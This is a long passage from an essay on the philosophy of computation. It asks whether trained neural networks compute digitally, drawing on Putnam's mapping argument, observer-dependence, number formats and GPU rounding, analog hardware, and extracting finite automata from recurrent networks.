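In 1988, Smolensky gave the connectionist form of the claim that networks are not digital. He was writing about networks as models of skills that people use without consciously following rules, such as understanding their native language. He proposed that the state of such a network is a vector of activations, and that a differential equation relates the vector's rate of change to its current state. Concepts correspond to patterns across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In general, only a description of the units can be complete and precise, while a description in terms of concepts and rules is incomplete, informal or approximate. Smolensky compared the description of the units to quantum mechanics and the description in terms of concepts and rules to classical mechanics.

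The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky took up the example, imagined units for simple features and worked out what would remain. The result included a hot liquid and a burnt odour, but also a brown liquid touching porcelain, which is specific to coffee in a cup. Doing the same subtraction with a can, a tree or a man instead of a cup gives a different result. The network therefore has a family of similar vectors for coffee, none of which is the symbol for coffee.

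On the mechanistic account, whether these vectors are digits of the same type depends on how the rest of the network treats them. They are not if later units respond to the differences between coffee in a cup and coffee in a can. If later units respond only to what the vectors have in common, the differences are like the small variations in voltage that a digital computer ignores. Smolensky thought that the similarity between the vectors played much the same role as an identical symbol would in a conventional program. The example is compatible with both possibilities, and only experiments on trained networks can decide between them.

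Some networks of the time had units that took only the values 0 and 1 and changed only at discrete time steps. Smolensky described these networks as simplified simulations of continuous systems. The units' values were multiplied by weights, and the same equations also made sense for values between 0 and 1. This reading suits the models Smolensky had in mind, but it fits a transformer poorly, because each layer usually has its own weights and nobody derives the layers from an underlying differential equation.

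Smolensky also pointed to the history of training. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert could analyse only simple learning networks, because their mathematics suited units that switch abruptly between two values. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the abrupt switch with a smooth curve, which made it possible to train more complex networks. This history shows that continuity helps with learning, but not that the finished network relies on it, since training may push a smooth unit to the flat ends of its curve, where it behaves like a switch.

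A network that Michael Jordan described in 1986 is better evidence. Its task was to produce a sequence of actions. Jordan treated it as following a continuous path that had to pass through a certain region for each action, rather than as a finite automaton that jumps from one state to the next. The network adjusted how it carried out one action to suit the actions that followed, as speakers do when they run sounds together. The path's position within a region affected the action, so the regions did not work as digits.

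The best defense of the digital view against Smolensky is that every digital description of a physical object is approximate. Smolensky grants that an ordinary computer is itself a dynamical system simulating an abstract machine. The difference between a computer and the networks he describes must therefore be that a computer's logic gates remove deviations from the symbolic description, while in the networks those deviations can affect the result.

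Researchers could measure this by sorting a network's hidden vectors into types, replacing each vector with the average for its type, and counting how often the output changes. If the output almost never changes, the symbolic description is about as accurate as an engineer's description of a chip. Frequent changes that depended on the context would support Smolensky's view, unless a better way of sorting the vectors removed them.

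How close a network comes to digital computation may depend on the task. Smolensky expected symbolic descriptions to be reasonably precise when a system recalls verbal rules and follows them one at a time, but only roughly right for skills it performs without such rules. A language model might therefore come close to digital computation when it works through an explicit procedure, but not when it judges whether a sentence sounds natural.

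## The view that the answer depends on how a network is observed and described

A researcher testing whether a network's hidden states work as digits first has to sort them into types, and there are many ways to sort the same activations. Some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that what a physical system computes depends at least partly on the person describing it.

### Putnam's mapping argument

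In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a simple account of physical computation. Under this account, a system performs a computation if someone can match its physical states to the computation's states so that both follow one another in the same pattern.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the trouble with this account using a rock that warms in the morning sun from a temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate whose output returns as its next input alternates between 0 and 1. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, so on the simple account it is a NOT gate with feedback.

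Putnam generalized the method in 1988. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, illustrates the proof with a finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs and runs through the states PQPQPQP, one per minute from 12:00 to 12:06. A rock whose complete physical state never repeats would be in seven different states at those times, p₀ to p₆. If state *a* is defined as "p₀, p₂, p₄ or p₆" and state *b* as "p₁, p₃ or p₅", the rock alternates between *a* and *b* just as the automaton alternates between P and Q. A different grouping would match the rock to a different automaton, and the method works for almost any object.

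Shagrir notes that if this counts as computing, the search for faster algorithms is pointless, because a rock already runs both the slow and the fast ones. Putnam used the result against the theory that the mind is a computer, since computing in this sense doesn't distinguish a brain from a rock. Neural networks face the same problem, because a network's hidden states rarely repeat exactly, so anyone with a record of one run could match it to any automaton.

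### The rotating point

Putnam's groupings are contrived, but Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with groupings that look natural. Their example is a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at the dot at fixed intervals and writes *r* if it is in the right half of its circle and *l* if it is in the left half. Suppose the dot turns 54 degrees between looks and starts 10 degrees into the right half. The record, with spaces added, is

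rrrrlll rrrllll rrrlll

and then it repeats. Kolen and Pollack call each run of r's with the run of l's after it a sentence. The dot spends equal time in each half, so the two runs in a sentence differ in length by at most one. Slower wheels give longer runs. The sentences from wheels of all speeds form a language, which in this field means a set of strings.

A finite automaton cannot recognize this language because it would have to count the r's, and it has too few states to count runs of every length. The language is context-free, meaning that a grammar can generate it by replacing single symbols without regard to their neighbours. One such grammar starts with the symbol S, replaces it with rSl any number of times, and finally replaces S with rl, rll or rrl.

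Now suppose the observer divides the circle into three equal regions, *r*, *c* and *l*. The same dot, with the same start and the same timing, gives

rrrccll rrcclll rrccll

and then repeats. Across all speeds, each sentence now has three runs of nearly equal length. Context-free rules can keep two runs in step but not three. The new language is context-sensitive, which means that generating it takes rules that can depend on a symbol's neighbours. It belongs to a higher class in the linguist Noam Chomsky's ranking of languages by complexity, although the wheels have not changed.

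A single wheel at a fixed speed produces only a few sentences, so the complexity in this example comes from pooling the sentences of many wheels. Kolen and Pollack therefore also simulated one system whose speed drifted chaotically. Its record looked context-free with two regions and context-sensitive with three.

They concluded that a physical system's computational complexity depends on both the system and how it is observed, so it is not an intrinsic property like mass. They also considered the reply that the wheel's speed and angle serve as a stack, the kind of memory a machine needs for context-free languages. They answered that a stack lets a machine add or remove symbols at any step, which a wheel does not. The runs match only because the wheel turns steadily and the observer divided the circle into equal parts.

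The example shows that a complex record is poor evidence that the machinery behind it is complex. It is a weaker argument against the mechanistic account, under which a state counts as a digit only if the system itself responds to the state's type. The letters r and l exist only in the observer's notes, and the wheel doesn't respond to them.

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, applied the argument to recurrent networks. Researchers had begun to cluster the networks' hidden states and extract a finite automaton from the transitions between clusters. Kolen objected that two states count as one state of an automaton only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Two hidden states can be close together without meeting this condition.

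Kolen's example was a network with three hidden units and no input, which outputs A if the first unit's activation is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, all of which gave the output A. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole range of states the network visits. However small the clusters are, they eventually split. An automaton built from them would seem to change state at random, even though the network is deterministic.

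Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias is what makes such a network equivalent to a finite automaton. But the example is also evidence against this, because anyone who ran the network would find that these clusters do not work as states, whatever they had hoped to find. The network was an illustration with no task to perform, so it shows that clustering can fail but not how often it fails in trained networks.

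### One gate, two logical functions

A different kind of observer-dependence affects ordinary logic gates. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) define computation as indeterminate when a physical system potentially computes several functions and no fact determines which one it computes. The standard example is a gate with two inputs whose output is low only when both inputs are low. It is an OR gate if high voltage counts as 1, and an AND gate if low voltage counts as 1.

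| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 (OR) | If low is 1 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir puts this gate in a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. In one arrangement, a high input represents pressure on that side and a high output represents pressure on either side, so the gate computes OR. In another, a low input represents pressure on that side and a low output represents pressure on both sides, so the same gate computes AND. Shagrir holds the semantic view of computation, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent.

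The philosopher Frances Egan rejects this diagnosis in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, published on The Brains Blog. Egan argues that the gate's causal organization fixes how it responds to each voltage, and that the relevant outside facts are also causal. On this view, once the response to every combination of voltages is specified, representation has nothing left to determine. This argument is right about the arm's movements. But Egan also holds that a computational theory states which mathematical function a system computes, and the voltages alone do not determine whether the gate computes OR or AND. Shagrir challenges Egan to either identify what else determines the function or treat the function as a convenient way of talking.

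Philosophers who leave out representation usually accept the ambiguity. According to Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation by the physical states involved, such as the two ranges of voltage, and treats AND and OR as two logical descriptions of it. No two devices then perform the same computation, because their voltages always differ slightly. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this problem by grouping voltages according to how the device treats them. A gate that separates 0–4 volts from 5–10 volts then performs the same computation as one that separates 0–5 from 6–10. Piccinini holds that relabelling changes the description but not the device or its abilities. He allows that a gate may implement several functions, and uses the wider system to determine which is relevant.

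Doherty argues that accepting the ambiguity leads to absurdity. In a system with NOT, AND and OR gates, swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, and leaves NOT unchanged. The two digits therefore have the same structural role, so if only structure distinguishes digits, there is only one digit. This is a problem for accounts that refer only to abstract structure. A mechanist can reply that two states can play symmetric roles and still be two states. The gate in the table responds differently to two highs than to two lows, which is enough to make high and low different types.

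Because of this ambiguity, researchers who find a unit in a network that behaves like this gate cannot tell from its activations alone whether to call it AND or OR. The ambiguity does not affect whether the unit is digital, since the gate has two types of state on either reading.

Shagrir also uses a neural network to argue that an account of computation should include representation. The n-queens puzzle is to place *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none attacks another. A network with one unit per square can solve it by settling into a stable pattern of activity. A spin glass, a type of magnetic system, can have the same abstract causal structure, and the same mathematics describes how it settles. Yet the scientists who describe the network as computing do not describe the spin glass that way. For Shagrir, the difference is that the network's states represent the positions of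 queens. On the mechanistic account, the difference is that the network has the function of computing. People built the network to solve puzzles, so the example fits both explanations.

### Restrictions on the mapping

Putnam's argument works only if physical states can be grouped in any way after the fact, and most replies restrict how they can be grouped. The counterfactual condition requires the match between physical and computational states to hold in situations that did not occur. The rock fails this condition because, if it were at temperature T in the evening, it might cool instead of warming to T+1. The causal condition requires each physical state to cause the next. The rock fails this too, because the sun, rather than the rock's previous state, makes it warmer.

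Networks can easily meet these conditions. A researcher can run a network on inputs it has never received, set its hidden state to any value, and observe the effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases its account of implementation on causal relations of this kind.

David Chalmers added the requirement that a physical system have a separate part for each component of the computation, such as each of two memory cells. Putnam's construction fails this requirement because it uses the state of the whole rock at each moment. Trained networks may also fail it. If a network stores two variables as two directions in the activation space of the same hundred units, no unit belongs to only one variable, so the network meets the requirement only if a direction can count as a physical part.

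Even under these conditions, any object implements an automaton with only one state, as Chalmers accepts. The spin glass also meets the conditions, because its particles are separate and affect one another.

The 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation* adds a condition about information, which Anderson and Piccinini call physical-computational equivalence in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. As a system runs, its physical states must carry exactly the same information about the computation as the computational states they map onto. The rock also fails this condition, because its temperature reveals how far the sequence 0101 has progressed, which can't be determined from the label 0.

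According to Kersten's (2026) review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini distinguish three grades of description. A weak description only matches states and transitions. A robust one also satisfies the condition about information, and a strong one describes a system that someone could use to compute. Anderson and Piccinini count a system as computing if it has a robust description. They argue that even a more careful version of Putnam's argument, modelled on Chalmers's work, produces only weak descriptions.

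The rotating dot also fails the condition. The dot's exact position and speed determine how many more r's will follow before the first l, which the letter r alone does not show. Adding a grammar does not help, because the grammar does not specify the length of each run, which the wheel's speed has already fixed. This holds for both two and three regions, so neither language is a computation that the wheel performs.

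### A test for hidden states

Anderson and Piccinini's condition suggests a test for a network. Suppose a researcher has sorted a network's hidden states into a finite number of classes and written down how each input moves the network from class to class. The exact activations within a class must then say no more about later classes than the class itself does. For a hidden vector *h* in class *C*,

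P(later classes | *h*, later inputs) = P(later classes | *C*, later inputs)

A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so *h* and the later inputs determine everything that follows. The equation therefore holds only if every vector in the class leads to the same sequence of classes given the same inputs. This condition is close to the definition Kolen used, and Kolen's network does not meet it, because nearby vectors with the same output later give different outputs.

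For example, a recurrent network might read 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s is even or odd. One hidden unit is near 0.1 for even and near 0.9 for odd, and activations are classed as even below 0.5 and odd above it. If every input shrinks small deviations from 0.1 and 0.9, the exact activation soon stops mattering, and the class is enough to predict later classes. Suppose instead that every input increases any deviation towards 0.5 by 10%. A deviation of 0.05 then crosses the midpoint after 22 inputs, and one of 0.01 after 39. Predicting when the network will lose count therefore requires the exact activation, not just the class. A researcher who tested only strings of ten digits would miss the difference between the two cases.

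The test is narrower than the original condition, which concerns the whole course of a computation. Read strictly, that condition would also count traces of the past against a system. A memory cell's exact voltage might depend slightly on what the cell held before, and it would be odd to deny that a computer computes for that reason. The test avoids this problem by considering only later classes, but it then also needs the counterfactual condition, so that a match during a single run is not enough.

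The robust mapping account may not have been meant for trained networks. In a commentary for The Brains Blog, Danielle Williams observes that the book uses this account for artifacts and the mechanistic account for biological computation. A trained network falls in between, because people build it but do not design its hidden states.

### What is left to the observer

Even with all these restrictions, one system can have several correct descriptions. Suppose a two-input gate works with low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate if low and middle both count as 0, and an OR gate if middle and high both count as 1. Both groupings pass the test, because swapping input voltages that a grouping counts as the same never changes whether the output counts as 0 or 1.

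Anderson and Piccinini accept cases of this general kind. In The Brains Blog's *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, they reply to the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski that one computation can be embedded in another and a system can robustly perform both. The gate computes a function of three values, and AND and OR are simplifications of it. An observer chooses which function to mention, but the gate's behaviour makes each description true.

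In The Brains Blog's *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, André Curtis-Trudel compares computational descriptions to counting. The same pile of cardboard is fifty-two cards or one deck, but this doesn't make counting trivial, because the question asked determines which answer is relevant. Curtis-Trudel suggests that scientists should likewise choose the computational descriptions that serve their aims, without looking for a general line between systems that compute and systems that do not. Anderson and Piccinini reply that each way of dividing the pile has exactly one correct count, whereas Putnam's groupings capture nothing about how a system works.

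The card example supports both sides, since people choose the question to suit their purpose, but that does not make every answer correct. Someone has to propose the classes for a network, but experiments then show whether those classes match how the network works.

The observer also has to decide how many failures to tolerate, and over how many inputs. Even a computer chip occasionally makes an error, so a test that allowed no exceptions would exclude every physical machine. A sorting that puts every hidden state in one class always passes, because there is no other class to move to, so the classes should at least account for differences in the network's output.

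Once researchers have settled these standards, the observer no longer decides whether any sorting into finitely many classes meets them. Finding a sorting that does is good evidence of digital states, at least for the range of inputs tested. Failing to find one is weaker evidence against such states, because the researchers may have tried the wrong sortings.

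## Whether running on a digital computer makes a network digital

Most trained networks run on chips that provide one way of sorting hidden states into finitely many classes, because they store every activation as a pattern of bits. Often there are 16 bits, which can form only 65,536 patterns. One could quickly argue that all these networks are therefore digital, since the patterns are finite in number, the chip's logic gates remove small variations in voltage, the memory addresses put the patterns in order, and the program is a rule that covers every input.

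The computer is digital, as the argument says, but that alone doesn't make the network digital. Suppose a laptop simulates the device described earlier that adds electric currents. The laptop works on bits, column by column, but to learn how the device adds, one has to look at its wires, not the laptop's circuits.

Unlike most simulated things, such as a storm that makes nothing wet, a simulated network does the real task, such as sorting images or predicting words. The computer therefore performs two computations at once. It does arithmetic on bits, and through that arithmetic it carries out the network's transformation of activations. Interpretability researchers want to distinguish a network that has settled into two internal states, such as odd and even, from one that tracks a temperature. They can't do so by noting that the arithmetic is digital, because that is true of every network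 on the chip.

### Bit patterns and quantities

A defender of the quick argument can answer that the chip's bit patterns might also be the network's own digits. Many language models use BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for a number's sign, eight for its scale and seven for its fraction. The table shows three activations in this format and what each contributes to the next unit through a weight of 0.5.

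| Activation | Bits in BF16 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0011111110000000 | 0.5 |
| 0.99609375 | 0011111101111111 | 0.498 |
| −1 | 1011111110000000 | −0.5 |

The bit patterns for 1 and 0.996 differ in eight bits but have almost the same effect, while the patterns for 1 and −1 differ in only one bit and have opposite effects. The unit's formula explains both facts using only the values of the numbers.

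This doesn't settle the matter, because different digits only have to affect the processing differently, and the chip does respond differently to different patterns. On the mechanistic account, the answer depends on the patterns' function. If the patterns are the network's digits, replacing one with its neighbour is a mistake, like reading a 0 as a 1. If they are only a fine scale for quantities, the network should work about as well with a coarser scale or in a different physical medium.

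### Changing the medium

A computation is medium-independent if different physical materials can carry it out because its rule doesn't refer to their specific properties. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) describes the view that all physical computation is medium-independent as common in philosophy of mind. Trained networks offer an unusually direct test of this view, since engineers regularly move them between number formats or types of chip.

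Some of these changes are drastic. Engineers can store each of a model's weights in four bits, which allow only 16 values, and expand it to 16 bits for the multiplication, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Analog chips go further and multiply without using bits. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance, and the chip applies an activation to the cell as a voltage. The current through the cell equals the conductance times the voltage, so it is proportional to the weight times the activation. The currents from a column of cells add up in a shared wire, and a converter turns the total back into bits.

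Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated such chips in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, using converters with only six bits, or 64 levels. The simulation included errors in setting and reading the conductances, and a day of drift. They tested an image classifier, ViT-B/16, and a language model, Phi-4, without retraining either.

| Model | Ordinary arithmetic | Analog, unadapted | Analog, adapted |
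|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% |
| Phi-4 | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

The adaptation changes the numbers on the chip but not the function the network computes. Suppose a layer has the four outputs 8, 0, 0 and 0. The converter's range must reach 8, so its 64 levels lie far apart. A suitable matrix turns these outputs into −4, 4, 4 and 4, which fit in half the range, and applying the same matrix again recovers the originals. Karfakis and Gupta build such matrices into the stored weights and undo their effect digitally afterwards. They also subtract the average input beforehand and add back its fixed contribution at the end.

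This is good evidence against treating the bit patterns as the network's digits. Both the stored weights and the numbers reaching the converters change, yet without hardware errors the outputs would be exactly the same. With the errors, Phi-4 loses 2.2 percentage points. The two versions share a set of relations between quantities.

Only part of the computation becomes analog, however. The matrix products inside attention stay digital, as do the first and last layers, and the results from each analog array pass through converters. Smaller language models also lost more accuracy. Physical chips have run smaller networks. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports running a speech network with 45 million weights on more than 140 million memory devices, without retraining it for the hardware.

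These results also do not show that the networks are analog, because a network whose hidden states fell into a few well-separated groups would tolerate small errors too. The experiments are evidence against 65,536 types per activation, but they do not settle whether training produces a smaller number of types.

### When the order of addition matters

The hardware can still affect what a network does, because computers round after each addition. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. None of these numbers has an exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the rounding errors depend on how the additions are grouped.

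The effect is larger in BF16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

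Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run language models, split long sums into parts that they add in parallel. The split depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, the number of requests handled together. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 combinations of these conditions, always picking the most probable token. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation across these combinations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format.

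In one example, two runs produced the same text until the next word was either "know" or "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs picked different words, and each continued from its own word. Errors in analog hardware can have the same effect, according to *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), because all later predictions depend on text that includes the wrong token.

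Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model's text changed across three types of GPU. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test, produced different text on at least two of them. With 32-bit arithmetic, at most 0.51% did. Even then, the gap between the two highest token scores was bit-for-bit identical across GPUs at only 2% to 4% of positions.

Rounding changes which token is picked only when it shifts the gap between the top two tokens by more than the size of that gap. At about 1% of positions, the leading token is at most about 10% more probable than its rival, and BF16 rounding typically shifts that ratio by about 6%. Ten times more precision makes changes ten times rarer, but they never stop, because picking a token has no safety margin like a logic gate's.

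Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues did this for the layers that multiply by weights, and the outputs of those layers then matched exactly on all three GPUs. Fixing the order usually slows the computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier method from Thinking Machines Lab. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation to batch sizes rising and falling with the number of users.

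Most services therefore let the last bits vary. A memory cell that returns 1 instead of 0 has malfunctioned, but two GPUs that produce slightly different activations from the same prompt have both done their arithmetic correctly, and engineers usually accept either result. On an account that defines computation by function, the exact bits are digits for the chip, but the network does not generally have the function of preserving them.

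### A network that computes by rounding

Rounding can also be part of how a network works. Without activation functions, a network's layers are linear, and any number of linear layers can do no more than one. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network without activation functions in which rounding made the computation nonlinear.

The network used a 32-bit format in which the smallest normal number above zero, *m*, is 2⁻¹²⁶. Some software replaces anything closer to zero with zero, which makes addition nonlinear near zero. For example, the sum of 2.5*m*, −1.6*m* and *m* should be 1.9*m*. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0.9*m*, which becomes zero, so the total is *m*. Adding the last two first gives −0.6*m*, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5*m*.

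OpenAI scaled the network's activations down to this range and trained it to recognize handwritten numerals. With backpropagation, the network reached 92% accuracy on new images. Backpropagation could not make use of the rounding because it works from the network's formulas, which are linear. OpenAI then used evolution strategies, which estimate how to improve the weights without relying on those formulas, and accuracy rose to 96.7%.

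An explanation of this network must include the number format, because in exact arithmetic its layers would be equivalent to a single layer. But the network uses the format's dead zone around zero rather than the bit patterns themselves. Outside that zone, activations still vary in small steps, and an analog circuit that ignored weak signals could provide a similar nonlinearity. Researchers therefore can't always ignore the hardware, but this example does not make all 65,536 bit patterns in BF16, or the far larger number in a 32-bit format, types of digit for the networks that use them.

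### Precision and computing power

Number formats also limit which functions a network can compute. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can compute anything a Turing machine can if its activations can have unlimited precision. Their units leave a sum between 0 and 1 unchanged, and replace anything lower with 0 and anything higher with 1.

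The proof stores a whole memory in one activation. Imagine a stack of *s* identical counters, and let the activation be

q = 1 − 2⁻ˢ

so that an empty stack is 0, one counter is 1/2, two are 3/4 and three are 7/8. To add a counter, the network replaces q with q/2 + 1/2. To remove one, it replaces q with 2q − 1. To check whether the stack is empty, it doubles q and applies the cut-off at 1, which gives 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other. Three such stacks and a finite set of control states are enough to imitate any Turing machine.

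Siegelmann and Sontag designed a neural network with fewer than 100,000 units that works as a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. Their *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992) gives a version with about 1,000 units. They also suggested that continuous-time networks might be able to do the same. Universality here depends on unlimited precision, since networks of all-or-none units, like McCulloch and Pitts's, are only finite automata.

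The construction fails on real hardware. BF16 can represent the activation for eight counters, 1 − 2⁻⁸, but the activation for nine rounds to 1. Removing a counter then gives 2 × 1 − 1, which is still 1, so the stack can never become empty again. A 32-bit format fails the same way at the 25th counter.

Siegelmann and Sontag's idealized network is hard to classify under the definition of digital computation. It reproduces the behaviour of a Turing machine, the standard example of a digital device. But the activation that encodes its stack is not a digit, because it can take infinitely many values and the gaps between them shrink towards zero. This activation can store a string of any length, but only if nothing disturbs it.

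A digital computer rounds activations, so any recurrent network running on one has finitely many states. A network with 1,000 activations of 16 bits has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 4,800 digits. Such a network is a finite automaton in the mathematical sense, but so is every computer with limited memory, and the number of possible states is not evidence of how training has organized them.

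A transformer's memory grows with the text because the model can use the vectors for all earlier tokens, but fixed precision still limits what each vector can hold. Suppose attention averages a yes-or-no feature over 1,000 tokens. If 500 tokens have the feature, the average is 0.5, and if 501 have it, the average is 0.501. BF16 stores both as 0.5, so later layers can't recover the difference from that activation. Spreading the count over more activations allows larger exact counts, but a vector of fixed size and precision has finitely many values, so it can't hold an exact count for texts of every length. The model could avoid this limit by writing the count out as tokens, because the string of tokens can grow.

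### Maley's dilemma

The argument from changing the medium assumes there is a principled way to tell which processes are medium-independent. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023), Maley argues that the mechanistic account does not provide one, because it has only two ways to establish medium independence and both fail.

Suppose researchers start by observing a system and find that its output depends on only some of its physical properties. This is true of a neuron, whose firing depends on voltage and not on colour. It is also true of the cylinder lock mentioned earlier and of a lawn sprinkler, which turns water pressure and nozzle position into a jet. The lock and the sprinkler also have functions, so by this test both would compute.

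Suppose instead that the rule must be abstract from the start, like the truth table for AND. Digital computers then count as computing, because people build them to follow such rules. But no one defined a rule for neurons to follow, so a brain would count as computing only if someone stipulated one.

Maley adds that a silicon circuit's ability to produce the same pattern of spikes as a neuron does not show that spiking is medium-independent. People can make corkscrews in many ways too, and mechanists do not regard corkscrews as medium-independent. Maley would still require mechanisms for computation, but he would also require that they process representations, as in his account of analog computation. Differential gears, which let a car's wheels turn at different speeds, would then compute only in mechanical analog computers, where their rotation represented a variable.

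Fuentes replies for the mechanists that Piccinini's 2020 version of the account is stricter, because it requires that both the mechanism and whatever it processes can be built in different ways. Mousetraps fail this test because, however they work, they have to catch mice. Fuentes excludes the sprinkler because its function hardly depends on how fast it turns, but the mousetrap example suggests a simpler reason, that a sprinkler has to deliver water.

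Fuentes partly accepts the case of the lock. If the lock's function is to open only for the right pattern, a magnetic card reader can perform the same function with a different kind of pattern, so the lock can implement a computation. Few people would object to saying that a card reader computes, which makes this conclusion less absurd. But the conclusion depends on how broadly one describes the lock's function, so Fuentes preserves the account by making it rely more on how someone chooses to describe the system.

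Chirimuuta (2024) raises another objection in *The case against medium independence*, arguing that medium independence is never the efficient way to process information because it leaves some of a system's physical potential unused. Analog chips support the point about efficiency. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that these chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as a common GPU, and the savings come from adding numbers by combining electrical currents. Yet the same trained network can run on both analog chips and GPUs. Efficiency may explain why an engineer or evolution would favour one medium, but it doesn't show that the computation is impossible in another.

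Maley's dilemma is less of a problem for artificial networks than for brains. People define an artificial network's operations in equations that mention no material, so the network meets the stricter demand for an abstract rule. It also has the right kind of sensitivity, so it computes in the generic sense on either reading, whether or not it is digital.

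## Evidence that training can produce a finite set of states

Training might sort a network's many hidden states into a much smaller number of types that could serve as its digits, even though the bit patterns on the chip are poor candidates. The clearest evidence comes from small recurrent networks, which researchers have converted into finite automata.

### Extracting an automaton

To extract an automaton from a recurrent network, a researcher runs the network on many sequences and records the hidden state after each. Sequences that end in the same hidden state count as one state of the automaton. The researcher then feeds in one more symbol from each state and records the next state and the network's output.

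If two sequences lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to any input that follows. Once every symbol leads from each recorded state to a recorded state, these states and transitions form a finite automaton that describes the network on inputs of any length.

In practice, researchers count hidden states as the same when they are close enough. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) reviews methods for doing this. The oldest method divides the range of each unit into equal intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a possible state. A network with 100 units and two intervals per unit has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so later methods cluster the hidden states that the network visits.

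Two hidden states in one cluster can lead to different clusters after the same symbol. Researchers commonly resolve such conflicts by keeping the more frequent transition. This makes the automaton deterministic, but it hides the failures that would show the clusters are not digits. In Kolen's network, for example, every cluster eventually split. An extracted automaton is much better evidence if it still predicts the network's behaviour on inputs far longer than those used to build it.

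### The streaming parity task

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted automata repeatedly while a network was learning. The network received 0s and 1s one at a time, and had to output 0 if the number of 1s so far was even and 1 if it was odd. An automaton with two states can do this. A 1 switches it between even and odd, and a 0 leaves it where it is. Starting from even, it processes the input 10110 as follows:

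| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the digits affects the earlier outputs but not the last one. For example, the input 10 gives the outputs 1 and 1, while the input 01 gives 0 and 1.

The network had a single recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units. Van Rossem and Saxe started it with small random weights and trained it on every sequence of up to ten symbols. The trained network was still accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

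Two hidden states counted as the same state of the automaton if they were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. At first the automaton had only a few states, and its outputs were random. It then grew into a tree, with a separate branch for each training sequence. Such a tree amounts to a list of memorized answers, and has no transitions for an eleventh symbol. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. The error on longer sequences then fell suddenly, at the same moment for every length.

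Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging of hidden states to continuity. Suppose two sequences require the same outputs from then on, and the network gets one right and the other wrong. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving the second hidden state towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer. Training reduces the error in small steps, and this movement is sometimes the quickest way to reduce it.

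They turned this idea into a simplified mathematical model of two nearby hidden states, in which training can adjust the states and their outputs freely. In the model, the two states merge if

y*₁,ᵢ = y*₂,ᵢ for every continuation i, and C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

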